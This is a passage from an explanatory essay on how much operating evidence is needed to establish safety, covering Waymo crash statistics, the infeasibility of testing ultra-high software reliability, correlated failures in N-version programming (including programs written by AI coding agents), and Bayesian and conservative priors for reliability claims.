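The evidence about deaths is much weaker. At RAND's benchmark rate, we would expect about three deaths in 271.3 million miles. A fleet as dangerous as human drivers would have about a 5.2% chance of causing none. Even if nobody had died in a crash involving a Waymo, the record would have fallen just short of showing, with 95% confidence, that the cars do better than the benchmark.

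People have in fact died in such crashes. The Los Angeles Times' *L.A. now has more driverless cars, involved in more crashes* (2026) describes three, and in none of them did the Waymo appear to be at fault:

- In San Francisco, a collision of at least five vehicles and an empty Waymo killed one person. Humanoid Liability, a website that tracks robotaxi incidents, dates it to 19 January 2025.
- In Arizona in September 2025, a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo, and the impact threw him into the path of another car.
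- In Dallas in August 2026, a pedestrian died in a crash that involved a Waymo and other vehicles. This was after the period that Waymo's latest figures cover.

The list may be incomplete. Waymo includes fatal crashes in its category of serious injury or death but doesn't publish a separate count of them. It says this is because it has driven too few miles to detect a difference.

Waymo's two fatal crashes in 271 million miles before July 2026 can't be directly compared with RAND's benchmark of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. RAND's benchmark counts people killed per mile driven by all vehicles. The Waymo figure would count each Waymo's involvement in a fatal crash, whoever caused it, per mile driven by Waymos alone. Waymo gives the example of two cars that each drive 100 miles and then collide. Together they have had one crash in 200 miles, but each car has been in one crash in 100 miles.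 If one of them is a robotaxi and only its miles count, it looks twice as dangerous as the traffic around it, even though both cars have the same crash rate. Police-reported crashes in the United States involve 1.8 vehicles on average, so the distortion is large.

Teoh and colleagues' data allow a fairer comparison. In their four urban areas, human drivers were involved in 4,895 fatal crashes in about 222 billion miles, or 2.2 per 100 million miles. At that rate, human drivers would have been involved in about six fatal crashes over Waymo's 271 million miles. Waymo is publicly known to have been involved in two. A fleet with the human rate would have a 6% chance of two or fewer, so the record suggests that Waymo does better, but the evidence falls just short of 95% confidence. With one more fatal crash, the equivalent figure, the chance of three or fewer, would be 15%. The comparison is rough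 because the human data stop at the end of 2024, leave out Atlanta and cover a different mix of streets from the one Waymo drives.

The record is evidence against Waymo's cars being much more dangerous than human drivers. With two fatal crashes, the 95% upper bound on Waymo's rate is 2.3 per 100 million miles, about the same as the human rate. At the end of 2024, there were too few miles to support even this conclusion. Teoh and colleagues found no fatal crash in the first 50 million miles, but a fleet as dangerous as human drivers would have had a 33% chance of having none over that distance.

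### Involvement and fault

Counting crashes regardless of fault avoids arguments about blame, but it also counts other people's mistakes against the robotaxi. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* reviewed 78 crashes from August 2025 to March 2026 in which someone was hurt or an airbag deployed. In 48 of them, another vehicle hit the Waymo from behind. Only four seemed to the reviewers to involve mixed or unclear fault, not counting several in which the Waymo had stopped in a bad place. Even a robotaxi that never made a mistake would be in some fatal crashes caused by other people.

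A robotaxi can also contribute to a crash without touching anyone. In October 2025 a routing error sent a Waymo onto a freeway near the Golden Gate Bridge that it wasn't qualified to use, where it stopped in a traffic lane. A car swerving around it hit a pickup truck, which broke through a railing and fell more than 15 feet. The truck's two passengers complained of back pain. Waymo's safety comparison would leave this crash out because it happened on a freeway and nothing hit the Waymo. The comparison also leaves out human drivers who cause crashes without being hit, so it is fair in that respect, but both crash rates omit some of the harm. This crash resembled an interaction failure between AI agents because one driver's cautious stop became dangerous through the way others responded.

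Crash rates per mile also provide little evidence about failures that affect a whole fleet. In early April 2026, robotaxis from the Chinese service Apollo Go suddenly stopped all over Wuhan, some on freeways, and several crashes seem to have followed. Apollo Go had announced in February that it had passed 118 million driverless miles, but those were not 118 million separate tests of the whole service.

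### When to put the cars on the road

A regulator who required proof about deaths before allowing driverless cars would have kept them off the road, because Waymo could collect its miles only by operating. Kalra and Groves (2017), also at RAND, argued for deploying self-driving cars once they are modestly safer than people. According to Waymo, which has a commercial interest in this argument, the study found that deploying such cars early could prevent more harm than waiting years for much safer ones.

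The argument is strong if the cars are safer. If the death rate on American roads had been 20% lower in 2013, about 6,500 fewer people would have died. But regulators can't use a count of deaths to apply a rule that allows deployment once cars are 10% safer, because confirming that improvement takes 51 billion miles of driving. Confirming it by counting injuries would still take about 720 million. Regulators would have to act on less direct evidence or wait until the cars were much more than 10% safer.

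Those who want more evidence point first to the narrow record. Analysts cited by Quartz (2026) note that Waymo's cars drive only on urban roads that the company has mapped in advance. Matthew Raifman, who studies autonomous vehicles at the University of California, Berkeley, told the Los Angeles Times that he hoped for "a slow stroll towards safe mobility" instead of a robotaxi race. David Harkey, the president of IIHS, accepts that the cars are safer than human drivers on a limited scale, but he says in IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) that the current data collection system isn't good enough to monitor a large expansion.

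The two sides disagree less about the existing record than about how far it applies to new roads, new cities and larger fleets. Kalra and Paddock proposed adaptive regulation as a way to proceed while that remains uncertain. Regulators would start with pilot schemes designed to produce evidence, have safety boards review it on a fixed schedule, and change the requirements as they learned more. Developers, insurers, the government and consumers would share liability during the pilots.

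Starting small limits the harm if a system is less safe than expected. If Waymo's cars had been twice as deadly as RAND's benchmark over their first 271 million miles, they would have caused about three more deaths than human drivers. That would have been a serious harm, but a regulator could still have stopped the expansion. Starting small protects much less against a blackout in the invented electricity market, where the first failure could affect the whole region.

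Some regulation already works this way. CBS News' *Miami police cruiser and Waymo collide, sending 1 to the hospital* reports that California banned Waymo's driverless taxis from freeways after a string of incidents, and that Waymo then suspended freeway driving everywhere. Waymo's safety comparison leaves out freeways. A single crash can also end a programme. Teoh and colleagues recall that Uber's self-driving programme shut down after a test car killed a pedestrian in 2018. Cruise, a rival of Waymo, stopped after one of its cars dragged a woman whom another vehicle had thrown into its path.

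To respond to crash rates as well as single crashes, a regulator needs to know how many miles each company drives. American companies have to report crashes but not mileage, and Waymo is the only large robotaxi operator that publishes enough mileage to calculate a rate. Teoh and colleagues want the government to require monthly mileage figures from every company, broken down by location and by whether a human was supervising. Without those figures, a regulator can't tell whether a Waymo competitor that reports few crashes has safer cars or has driven less.

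## Why can testing not demonstrate ultra-high software reliability?

Somebody dies on American roads about every 92 million miles, and Waymo has only just driven enough miles to compare its fatal crashes with those of human drivers. Some software has to meet far stricter limits. For civil airliners, the requirement engineers quote most often is less than one catastrophic failure condition in a billion hours of operation.

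Littlewood and Strigini don't find that limit excessive. They point out that a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years would still have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure, and that any one critical system is likely to be one of many on the aircraft.

At that rate, a 10% chance of failure corresponds to about 100 million flying hours. By the rule of three, confirming the limit with 95% confidence takes 3 billion failure-free hours, 30 times what the whole fleet would fly before retirement. Engineers call reliability ultra-high when the failure rate is so low that no feasible test would be expected to show a failure.

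### A million years of testing

Butler and Finelli (1993) calculated how long a direct test would take in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. Their example is a NASA system that might have to keep its probability of failure to one in a billion over a ten-hour mission, which is ten times stricter than the airliner limit. A system that just meets this requirement fails on average once in 10 billion hours.

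| Systems on test | Average wait for the first failure | Total operation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.14 million years | 10 billion hours |
| 10 | 114,000 years | 10 billion hours |
| 100 | 11,400 years | 10 billion hours |
| 10,000 | 114 years | 10 billion hours |

Running n systems at once makes the average wait for a failure n times shorter, but all n systems run during that wait, so the average total operating time before a failure stays the same. Each system also needs its own realistic stream of inputs. If 10,000 copies of a program all receive the same inputs, they fail together and count as one system.

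Waiting for a single failure isn't a good test either. Suppose the testers want to distinguish a system that fails once in 10 billion hours from one that fails ten times as often, and they accept a 5% risk of rejecting the good system. If they stop at the first failure, the bad system passes about 60% of the time. Waiting for three failures reduces that to about 1%, but it takes three times as much exposure, or 30 billion hours, which is 342 years with 10,000 systems. A test that allows no failures would take just as long, because the rule of three also requires 30 billion hours.

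### Finding and fixing the faults

When a program fails in testing, developers usually find the fault, repair it and carry on testing, so the failure rate falls. This is called reliability growth. Statisticians have built models that use the lengthening gaps between failures to estimate how reliable the latest version is. The models are meant to show high reliability from this trend long before a direct test could.

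These models can give accurate predictions for modest levels of reliability. Littlewood and Strigini applied one to a command and control system during testing and obtained these estimates, in units of running time:

| Failures so far | Total test time | Estimated mean time to the next failure |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 6,380 | 289 |
| 70 | 16,186 | 438 |
| 100 | 42,015 | 776 |
| 130 | 74,364 | 1,054 |

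Between the 40th failure and the 130th, test time grew almost twelvefold, but the mean time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. The growth slows because the faults left after the early repairs take longer to find, and removing each one helps less.

Butler and Finelli analyzed data from an earlier experiment on six programs. In one program, A1, the probability of failure on each input fell from 98% to about 0.08% over six stages of repair. The trend line they fitted shows the probability falling by a factor of about four with each stage.

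For a program that receives ten inputs a second, the mission limit allows fewer than three failures in 10¹⁵ inputs. If the trend continued, A1 would reach that level after its developers removed 23 faults. The 23rd would cause a failure about once in 10¹⁴ inputs, so finding it would take about 340,000 years of running. For the other five programs, finding the last fault would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years.

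A direct test of the same requirement would take 1.14 million years on average, so reliability growth shortens A1's testing only by a factor of about three. The last fault the testers have to find causes failures almost as rarely as the requirement allows. Even this threefold reduction assumes that a trend seen over six repairs holds for 17 more, at failure rates nobody has observed.

Adams found faults in large IBM systems that would each cause a failure about once in 5,000 years of operation, or about 23 times in a billion hours. If its failures were catastrophic, one such fault would exceed the airliner limit by a factor of 23. A ten-year test on one machine would have a 99.8% chance of missing it. A system with a thousand of these faults would fail about every five years, and repairing one would reduce its failure rate by only 0.1%.

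A repair can also introduce a new fault. Most growth models assume that repairs work, or average out the effects of bad ones. Littlewood and Strigini consider this unacceptable for safety-critical software, because there is no limit to how much damage a bad repair can do. In some large systems, reliability eventually levels off because another repair is as likely to make the program worse as better. They see no way to gain confidence in a repair except to run the program for a long time afterwards without a failure. This brings back the original problem, because without prior beliefs they would give only even odds that a program will run failure-free for as long again as it already has.

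### Several versions of the same program

Hardware engineers get high reliability from unreliable parts by installing spares. N-version programming applies the same idea to software. Separate teams write versions of a program from the same specification, the versions run side by side, and the system uses the output that most of them produce.

The arithmetic is attractive. Suppose each of three versions fails once in a million executions. The majority is wrong only if at least two versions fail together. If they fail independently, a given pair does so with probability p², and there are three pairs, so the system fails with probability

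3p² = 3 × (10⁻⁶)² = 3 × 10⁻¹².

At one execution a second, directly confirming a failure rate of about one in 100 million hours would take roughly 30,000 years of failure-free running. Confirming that a single version fails no more than once in a million executions takes 3 million executions without a failure, or 35 days.

The result of this calculation depends almost entirely on assuming independence. Without that assumption, Butler and Finelli put the probability of a system failure in any hour between zero and about 1 in 100.

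Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Designers already relied on pairs of such programs. The Airbus A310 compared two programs controlling its slats and flaps and disconnected the system if they disagreed, and railway signals around Gothenburg turned red when their two programs gave different answers. Both safeguards fail if the two programs make the same mistake at the same time.

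Knight and Leveson asked 27 students at two American universities to each write a Pascal program for a simple anti-missile system that used radar reflections to determine whether to launch an interceptor. The students were told not to discuss the project with each other, and each program had to pass 200 random tests before it entered the experiment. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on the same million random cases and compared their outputs with those of a heavily tested reference program.

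Six of the 27 programs never failed, and 23 of the 27 were right in more than 99.9% of cases. If the programs had failed independently, two or more would have failed together in about 127 cases, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026), but this happened in 1,255 cases. In two cases, eight programs failed at once.

Programs from the two universities shared faults. Four students assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles was the same as comparing the angles, which is true in exact arithmetic but not at the limited precision the programs used. More than one student checked whether three points lay on a straight line by looking for an angle of zero and forgot that 180 degrees also makes a straight line. Inexperience doesn't seem to fully explain the shared faults, because the most experienced real-time programmer in the group also made several of them.

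Some supporters of N-version programming attacked the experiment, and in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused them of misrepresenting it. Knight and Leveson acknowledged that the experiment was limited to one problem and that its longest program had only about 1,000 lines. They concluded only that the method may be less reliable than predicted by assuming that versions fail independently, and left open the possibility that it could still be useful.

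### Hard inputs

Programmers who work separately can still produce programs that fail on the same inputs, because some inputs are harder to handle than others. Suppose 1% of inputs are hard, and each program has a 10% chance of failing on a hard input and never fails on an easy one. Each program then fails on 0.1% of inputs. If their failures were independent, two programs would both fail on one input in a million. In fact, they both fail on 1% × 10% × 10%, or one in 10,000, which is a hundred times as often.

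The general formula uses θ, the probability that a randomly chosen version fails on a given input. Averaged over all inputs, the probability that two versions both fail is

E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ).

The first term is the value we would get if the versions failed independently. The second is the variance of θ, which measures how much difficulty varies between inputs and is zero only if every input is equally hard. Littlewood and Strigini use this argument to explain why using different versions improves reliability much less than it would if they failed independently.

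Testing can reveal this dependence only when joint failures are common enough to see. Butler and Finelli consider three versions that each fail once in 10,000 hours. Independence predicts a joint failure about once in 33 million hours. If the true rate is once in 100,000 hours, a year of testing still has about a 92% chance of showing no joint failure. Testers might take that as support for independence and overestimate the system's reliability by a factor of more than 300. Confirming ultra-high reliability would require measuring joint failures directly, which takes as long as testing the whole system.

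### The experiment repeated with AI agents

AI coding agents have made extra versions of a program easier to produce. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) gave Knight and Leveson's specification to five agent systems running 23 language models and asked for programs in Pascal, Python and Rust. Of the 69 attempts, 48 passed the 200 acceptance tests and were then tested on a million random cases.

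More than half of the 48 programs never failed. But two or more failed together in 429 cases, compared with about 115 expected if they had failed independently. Using different developers and languages didn't prevent these shared failures. Among the programs that sometimes failed, there were 158 pairs from different agent systems, and in 87 of those pairs both programs failed on exactly the same inputs. Many of the programs made the same geometric mistake. The specification asked whether three points would fit inside a circle of a given size, but these programs calculated the circle passing through all three points, which can be larger than the smallest circle containing them.

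Ron and colleagues still found a benefit from voting. They tried every possible set of three programs, and the average number of failures fell from 387 for a single program to 131 for a set. Much of the difference comes from one bad program, which failed 10,469 times and accounted for more than half of all the failures. The other 47 averaged 173 failures each. The worst sets still failed 419 times because voting can't correct a mistake that most of the programs in a set share.

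A broader comparison, *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), found that models' errors were more strongly correlated when the models were accurate or came from the same developer. Using agents from different developers may therefore reduce shared mistakes, but the remaining mistakes may become more alike as the models improve.

### Systems that rarely have to act

Butler and Finelli allow one exception. If a system receives inputs rarely and testers can run each test quickly, they can compress many years of use into a short time. A mission with fewer inputs can tolerate a higher probability of failure on each one, so it takes fewer tests to find out whether the system is good enough. With tests lasting a tenth of a second, the same one-in-a-billion mission limit gives these average waits for a first failure:

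| How often the system receives an input | Test time |
|---|---|
| Ten times a second | 1.14 million years |
| Once a minute | 1,900 years |
| Once an hour | 32 years |
| Once a day | 16 months |
| Once a month | 16 days |

Testers can't choose how often inputs arrive. Aircraft flight control needs at least about ten inputs a second. Systems with slower inputs tend to do more work on each one, so testing them at a tenth of a second per input may be unrealistic, and something has to check every answer. Accounting for reliability growth as faults are fixed doesn't help much. Butler and Finelli considered a system that receives one input a minute and can be tested 1,000 times faster than real time. For the six programs in their data, finding the last fault would still take between 19 and 66 years.

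A reactor's emergency shutdown system is a better candidate for testing because it seldom has to act. It takes 30,000 simulated demands without a failure to show with 95% confidence that the system fails less than once in 10,000 demands. If each demand takes ten minutes to simulate, one test rig can run them all in about seven months.

Cheap computing has made it feasible to run enough tests on more programs. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, a review of their own paper 20 years on, accept that engineers can now run very large numbers of tests on simulated hardware. The main doubt is then whether the test equipment feeds the program realistic inputs and whether the oracle, the reference used to judge which answers are correct, is right. If there is a 1% chance that the oracle would miss a catastrophic failure, a billion clean tests won't reduce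 that chance.

Ron and colleagues had a mild version of this problem. Because the specification was ambiguous, some programs used a different formula from the oracle's to compare an angle. The formulas agree in exact arithmetic but sometimes gave different answers at limited precision, and the experiment counted each disagreement as a failure of the program.

In the invented electricity market, the withdrawal rules also rarely apply, and a computer could simulate an hour of erratic prices in seconds. But the simulation would have to reproduce how all the firms' agents respond to each other. If it didn't, it could miss the joint withdrawal however many times the operators ran it.

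### What regulators accept instead

When Littlewood and Strigini wrote their original paper, the airliner limit excluded software faults. The aviation industry's guidelines, DO-178, set no numerical requirement for software errors, on the grounds that nobody could estimate their probability with enough confidence, and instead recommended good development practice and thorough documentation. Littlewood and Strigini objected that this approach demands a very low failure probability and then accepts evidence that can't establish it. In 2011 they reported that some people had called this a caricature, while others had used their argument to defend the guidelines, reasoning that certifiers are right not to ask for a number nobody can demonstrate.

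Littlewood and Strigini reject that defence. Good practice is a sensible way to build software, but it doesn't guarantee ultra-high reliability, and they found little hard evidence of how much each practice helps. For example, nobody was recording how often formally proved properties turned out to be false. A certifier choosing between two sets of practices still needs some idea of how often the systems approved under each will fail.

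*Computer Based Safety Systems* (2023), a guide for inspectors at Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), keeps one failure in 10,000 demands as the best reliability that anyone can currently justify for a single computer-based safety system. ONR assumes about three failures in ten demands unless developers make a strong case for a lower rate. To make that case, they must show that they built the system well, and a team independent of the suppliers must examine the finished product. ONR also strongly recommends statistical testing, which is feasible at this level of reliability.

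In the guide, ONR also cautions against assuming that systems fail independently. When a plant needs two different systems for its most important safety functions and one relies on a computer, ONR expects the other to work without a computer. It also warns inspectors about safety cases that combine small credits for several lower-grade computer systems, because the same software fault could disable more than one of them.

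*Licensing of safety critical software for nuclear reactors* (2026) says that assessors can't rely on testing the finished code alone. They also need evidence about how the developers built it and whether the staff were competent. The Regulator Task Force on Safety Critical Software, which wrote the report, consists of regulators and their technical advisers from nine countries. It considers its positions applicable to AI and machine learning in nuclear plants.

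The British figure is a judgement about one kind of system. Littlewood and Strigini complain that people often cite their work as if it set a universal limit of one failure in 10,000 or 100,000 demands. They had argued that the limit depends on the system and on how much evidence its developers can collect. A nuclear protection system might need only a few lines of code, while air traffic control relies on huge networks of interacting programs.

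Meanwhile, the requirements have become stricter. The protection system of the Sizewell B reactor was allowed fewer than one failure in 10 million demands, and the one proposed for Britain's next reactor design was allowed fewer than one in a billion. If ONR credits each computer-based system with one failure in 10,000 demands, two of them would together reach only one in 100 million, even if they failed independently.

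When the evidence falls short of the requirement, Littlewood and Strigini see three options: leave the system out of service, use it with limited confidence that it is safe enough, or start with a less strict requirement. They prefer to treat the last option openly as a political decision about acceptable risk, so that nobody has to stretch the technical evidence to justify it.

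## How far can knowledge from before deployment reduce the experience needed?

Engineers know a good deal about a reactor or an airliner before it first runs, because they have designed it, checked it and often built others like it. The calculations so far have ignored that knowledge, but Bayesian statistics can include it. An assessor states a probability distribution for the failure rate, called a prior, and then updates it with the operating record. This can greatly reduce the experience needed, but most of the reduction comes from the prior, so it is only as trustworthy as the reasons for believing the prior.

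### Updating a failure rate

The usual prior for a constant failure rate λ is the gamma distribution, whose density is proportional to

λ^(a−1) e^(−bλ).

The assessor chooses a and b, which is roughly equivalent to having already seen a failures in b years of operation. The average of the distribution is a/b.

Under the Poisson assumption, the probability of x failures in a record of length t₀ is proportional to λ^x e^(−λt₀). Bayes' theorem multiplies the prior by this probability, which gives

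λ^(a+x−1) e^(−(b+t₀)λ).

This is another gamma distribution, with a + x in place of a and b + t₀ in place of b. The update adds the real failures and years to the assessor's imaginary ones. After a clean record, the chance of no failure in a further period t is

((b + t₀) / (b + t₀ + t))^a.

Suppose the operators of the invented electricity market start with a = 1 and b = 30 years, so their average rate is one blackout in 30 years. They would give the market a 75% chance of running for ten years without a blackout. If it does, their average rate falls to one in 40 years, and the chance of another ten years without a blackout rises only to 80%.

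### The next equal period

Littlewood and Strigini also wanted to describe an observer with no prior knowledge. Setting a and b close to zero seems natural because it removes the imaginary failures and years. But when the record contains no failures, the total probability is then no longer finite, and the distribution can't predict anything. They instead treated every failure rate as equally likely, which amounts to a = 1 and b = 0. After a clean period t₀, the updated density is t₀e^(−λt₀). Averaging the chance of survival over all possible rates gives

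∫ e^(−λt) t₀ e^(−λt₀) dλ = t₀ / (t₀ + t),

where the integral runs from zero to infinity. If t equals t₀, the answer is one half. For this observer, a market that has gone five years without a blackout has an even chance of having one in the next five. A 95% chance of getting through the next 30 years would take 570 clean years. An even chance of running for a billion hours takes a billion clean hours, or about 114,000 years.

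The result agrees with the rule of three, because 95% of the updated distribution lies below 3/t₀. Unlike in the classical calculation, the 95% here is a probability about the failure rate. This probability depends on the flat prior, which Littlewood and Strigini admit is unrealistic.

### A million-hour system after a thousand hours

They therefore also considered an observer who already has beliefs about the system before testing it. The system must have an even chance of running for a million hours without failing, and it has just passed a 1,000-hour test without a failure. They asked what prior would allow the observer to conclude that the system meets the requirement.

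One such prior has a = 0.11 and b = 837.2 hours. But before the test began, an observer with this prior already gave the system a 45.8% chance of lasting a million hours. With another suitable prior, a = 0.5 and b = 332,333 hours, the initial chance is 49.9%. The test raises both figures to 50%, so it contributes very little.

A system that lasts a million hours must also get through the first thousand, so the observer's final confidence is roughly their initial confidence divided by the chance they gave the system of passing the test. This relationship depends little on the gamma distribution. The observer with the first prior gave the system a 92% chance of passing and learned little when it did. Someone who gave it an even chance would have doubled their confidence, but they would still have needed to start at 25% to reach 50%.

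Such confidence might come from the way the developers work. Suppose a development method has been used n times and has always produced a system that met its requirement. By Laplace's rule of succession, the probability that it succeeds next time is

(n + 1) / (n + 2).

After ten successes, the probability that the next system also succeeds is 11/12, which leaves about an 8% chance that it falls short. Reaching 99% takes 98 successes in a row. If the requirement is ultra-high reliability, each of those systems would need an enormous operating record before anyone could count it as a success.

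Even so, Littlewood and Strigini think the formula is probably optimistic, because a new product may differ from the earlier ones in ways that matter. They know of no convincing way to measure, for example, how similar an automatic landing system is to a fly-by-wire control system. They accept that a good development method and a long test without failures together justify more confidence than either alone, but they don't expect a dramatic improvement.

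### Two judgements and a curve

In *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, Winkler, Smith and Fryback make a stronger case for using prior knowledge. They object to priors meant to express ignorance, because different versions disagree badly when no failures have been observed. Their example is a new contrast agent, which radiologists give patients to make scans clearer. The old agent caused a serious reaction in 15 of every 10,000 patients, and the new one has caused none in 167. With a flat prior, the 95% bound on the new agent's risk is about 1.8%. With other standard "ignorance" priors, it can be as close to zero as one likes. Before any data, the flat prior also gives even odds that the agent harms more than half of all patients, which no radiologist would believe.

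Winkler, Smith and Fryback would rather have assessors say candidly what they believe. They suggest judging that the new agent's average risk is 0.15%, the same as the old agent's, and that there is a 95% chance its risk is below 0.75%. They fit a beta distribution (for separate trials, the counterpart of the gamma) to these judgements. After the 167 patients, this distribution gives an estimated risk of 0.022% and a 95% bound of 0.11%.

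The estimate is now about a seventh of the old agent's risk, but an agent as risky as the old one would have had a 78% chance of the same clean record. Most of the drop comes from the shape of the fitted curve, which gives even odds that the risk is below about one in 700 million. Neither judgement implies those odds. A cruder prior, with a 95% chance that the risk is 0.118% and a 5% chance that it is 0.75%, fits both judgements equally well. After the same 167 patients, it gives an estimate of 0.13%, about six times as high.

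This is a good reason for Littlewood and Strigini's demand that strong priors have a scientific foundation. The old agent's record may justify the two judgements, but it gives no evidence about the shape of the curve between them. For a contrast agent, the choice of curve soon stops mattering, because data from thousands more patients will outweigh any reasonable prior. For a blackout that might happen once in a thousand years, the operators' estimate would keep depending on the curve they chose, because they could not gather enough experience to outweigh it.

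Ignoring prior knowledge can also mislead. The medical test had no false positives in 13,000 results. Using a candid prior based on medical experts' advice, Winkler, Smith and Fryback put the chance that someone who tests positive is ill at 5.3%, about three times the figure from the rule-of-three bound. Their approach suits a decision that needs a realistic average, but an assessor who has to rule out a catastrophe needs to know how much of the answer depends on assumptions nobody can defend.

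### The worst prior that fits

Conservative Bayesian inference uses prior judgements without requiring a full prior distribution. The assessor states only the beliefs they can justify, then finds the most pessimistic conclusion among all the priors consistent with those beliefs.

Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues developed the method partly in response to the licensing of Britain's Sizewell B reactor (*Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*, 2011). Experts couldn't agree that the evidence for the reactor's main computer-based protection system supported a limit of one failure in 10,000 demands. At one stage, people seemed to reason that because they were fairly confident in one in 10,000, they could treat one in 1,000 as certain. Regulators eventually accepted one in 1,000 after reviewing the rest of the plant's protection, and later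 testing supported that figure.

This kind of reasoning hardly ever works before a system has any operating record. Suppose an expert is 99% confident that a system fails less than once in 2,000 demands. In the worst case, the remaining 1% is the probability that the system fails every time, so the overall chance of failure on the next demand is just over 1%. To bring that worst-case chance down to one in 1,000, the expert would need, for example, to be 99.91% confident that the system fails less than once in 10,000 demands.

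A little experience helps a lot because it quickly rules out systems that nearly always fail. After 50 demands without a failure, the expert's worst-case chance of failure drops from 1.05% to 0.057%. But it can never fall below one in 2,000, or 0.05%, because the expert has stated no belief about lower rates.

This floor disappears if the expert gives any nonzero probability to the system having no faults. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues think experts would find this belief easier to defend than a belief in a tiny failure rate. If a system is very simple and its developers have formally verified it, there may be a real chance that it has no faults.

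### Ninety percent confidence that a system cannot fail

Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022), in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation*, use this belief to predict how a system will behave over a limited future period. Suppose an assessor is 90% confident that a system can never fail in the way in question, and the system has a failure-free record of length t. The assessor knows nothing about how often it would fail if it did have a fault.

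Let u be the chance that a faulty system gets through one period of length t. It gets through the first period and fails in the next with probability u(1 − u). The assessor's chance of a failure in the next period is therefore

0.1u(1 − u) / (0.9 + 0.1u).

The denominator is the chance of a clean first period, whether or not the system has a fault. A faulty system would almost certainly have failed already if u is close to zero, and will probably survive the next period too if u is close to one. The chance of failure in the next period is highest, at about 2.6%, when u ≈ 0.49. Spreading the assessor's doubt over several possible failure rates can't raise it above this.

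The comparable figure for Littlewood and Strigini's observer with no prior knowledge is 50%. The improvement comes from prior confidence that the system has no relevant fault. If that confidence is θ, the worst-case chance of failure in the next period of equal length is (1 − √θ)/(1 + √θ).

| Prior confidence of no relevant fault | Worst-case chance of failure in a period t, before any record | Worst-case chance in the next t, after a clean t |
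|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90% | 52% |
| 50% | 50% | 17% |
| 90% | 10% | 2.6% |
| 99% | 1% | 0.25% |

With 90% prior confidence, the worst case is 10% before the system has run. The clean record then reduces it by a factor of about four. Raising the prior confidence from 90% to 99% reduces the worst case by a factor of ten, which would otherwise take a clean record about 15 times as long. If the assessor claims 90% confidence when the evidence supports only 50%, the true worst case is 17%, and the record would not reveal the mistake.

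The result also weakens as the prediction period grows. With 90% prior confidence, the worst-case chance of failure is 6% over the next 5t and returns to 10% over an unlimited future.

### RAND's miles again

Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, applied conservative Bayesian inference to RAND's question about self-driving cars. They supposed that a company aims to build cars 100 times safer than human drivers and that, before road testing, an assessor is 90% confident it has succeeded. Like RAND, they assumed that every mile carries the same chance of a death, independent of the other miles.

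In the worst case, the 90% belongs to cars that only just meet the goal, and the other 10% to cars slightly more dangerous than human drivers. The odds that the cars are at least as safe as people start at 9 to 1. After n miles without a death, they are

9 × e^(0.99Hn) to 1,

where H is the human death rate. Being 95% confident means odds of 19 to 1, so

n = ln(19/9) / (0.99H) ≈ 69 million miles.

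RAND's calculation requires 275 million miles, but its 95% is a classical confidence level, so the figure isn't strictly comparable. Zhao and colleagues also tried a prior confidence of 10%. The same formula gives the other two rows below.

| Prior confidence that the cars are 100 times safer than people | Miles without a death |
|---|---|
| 10% | 476 million |
| 50% | 273 million |
| 90% | 69 million |
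| 95% | 0 |

An assessor who starts with 95% confidence needs no driving, because they already believe the conclusion as strongly as the test requires. An assessor who starts with 10% needs more miles than RAND calculated. No amount of driving can show that the cars are better than the company's goal, because the assessor stated no belief about rates below that goal.

The saving also depends on nobody dying. RAND needed about 5 billion miles to confirm a death rate 20% below the human one, but Zhao and colleagues need 79 billion with the same 43 deaths. Their assessor's 90% confidence might rest on the possibility that the cars are so safe they almost never kill anyone. The deaths make that possibility very unlikely, which leaves mainly the possibilities to which the assessor gave the other 10%. Waymo's cars have already been in fatal crashes, so the figure of 69 million miles doesn't apply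 to them.

### What could justify 90% for an AI agent?

Simple programs are the best candidates for such confidence. Zhao (2016), in *On the Probability of Perfection of Software-based Systems*, considers it possible for sufficiently simple software never to fail in a given environment, though nobody can be certain that a particular program never will. Language models are extremely complex. Zhao and colleagues say that engineers can sometimes prove conventional software correct but can't do the same for machine-learning software.

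A track record could provide some support. Starting from no knowledge, if n similar systems have all turned out to be free of the fault, the probability that the next one is too is (n + 1)/(n + 2), which reaches 90% after eight systems. For the electricity market, this would require eight comparable markets run by agents from different firms, each with a record long enough to show that a joint withdrawal couldn't happen there.

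A more promising approach is to base confidence on something simpler than the agents. Zhao and colleagues suggest basing the prior for self-driving cars on safety subsystems that don't use machine learning, such as one that only brings the car to a safe stop. *Littlewood and Rushby's Approach Through Specialist Architecture* explains the mathematics for a system in which a complex part does the normal work and a simple part puts the system into a safe state if the complex part fails dangerously. If the complex part fails on a fraction p of demands, and the simple part has probability q of containing any fault, the chance that both fail on a given demand is at most p × q.

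Multiplying p by q is valid here, unlike multiplying failure probabilities in N-version programming, because a simple part with no faults works even on the hard inputs. If p and q are both one in 1,000, the product is one in a million. But both parts could share a mistake, for instance because their designers misunderstood what the system had to do. If the chance of a shared mistake is one in 100,000, the total is about 1.1 in 100,000, most of it from the shared mistake.

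In the electricity market, the simple part might be a rule that limits how much supply agents can withdraw in any ten minutes. The rule would need only a few lines of code, and engineers could try to prove that the code does what they intended. Ninety percent confidence in that rule might be reasonable, but it would not extend to the agents. It would also be misplaced if the designers had set the limit too high or overlooked another way for agents to withhold power.

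Confident assessments of expensive systems have been badly wrong. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini recall that early Space Shuttle software had a 1 in 67 chance per flight of failing to start properly, and that the first version of the Ariane 5 rocket's control system was certain to destroy the rocket. In a later paper, *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt* (2024), they cite the Boeing 737 MAX and Fukushima as examples of assessments made before operation that failed badly.

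### Expanding step by step

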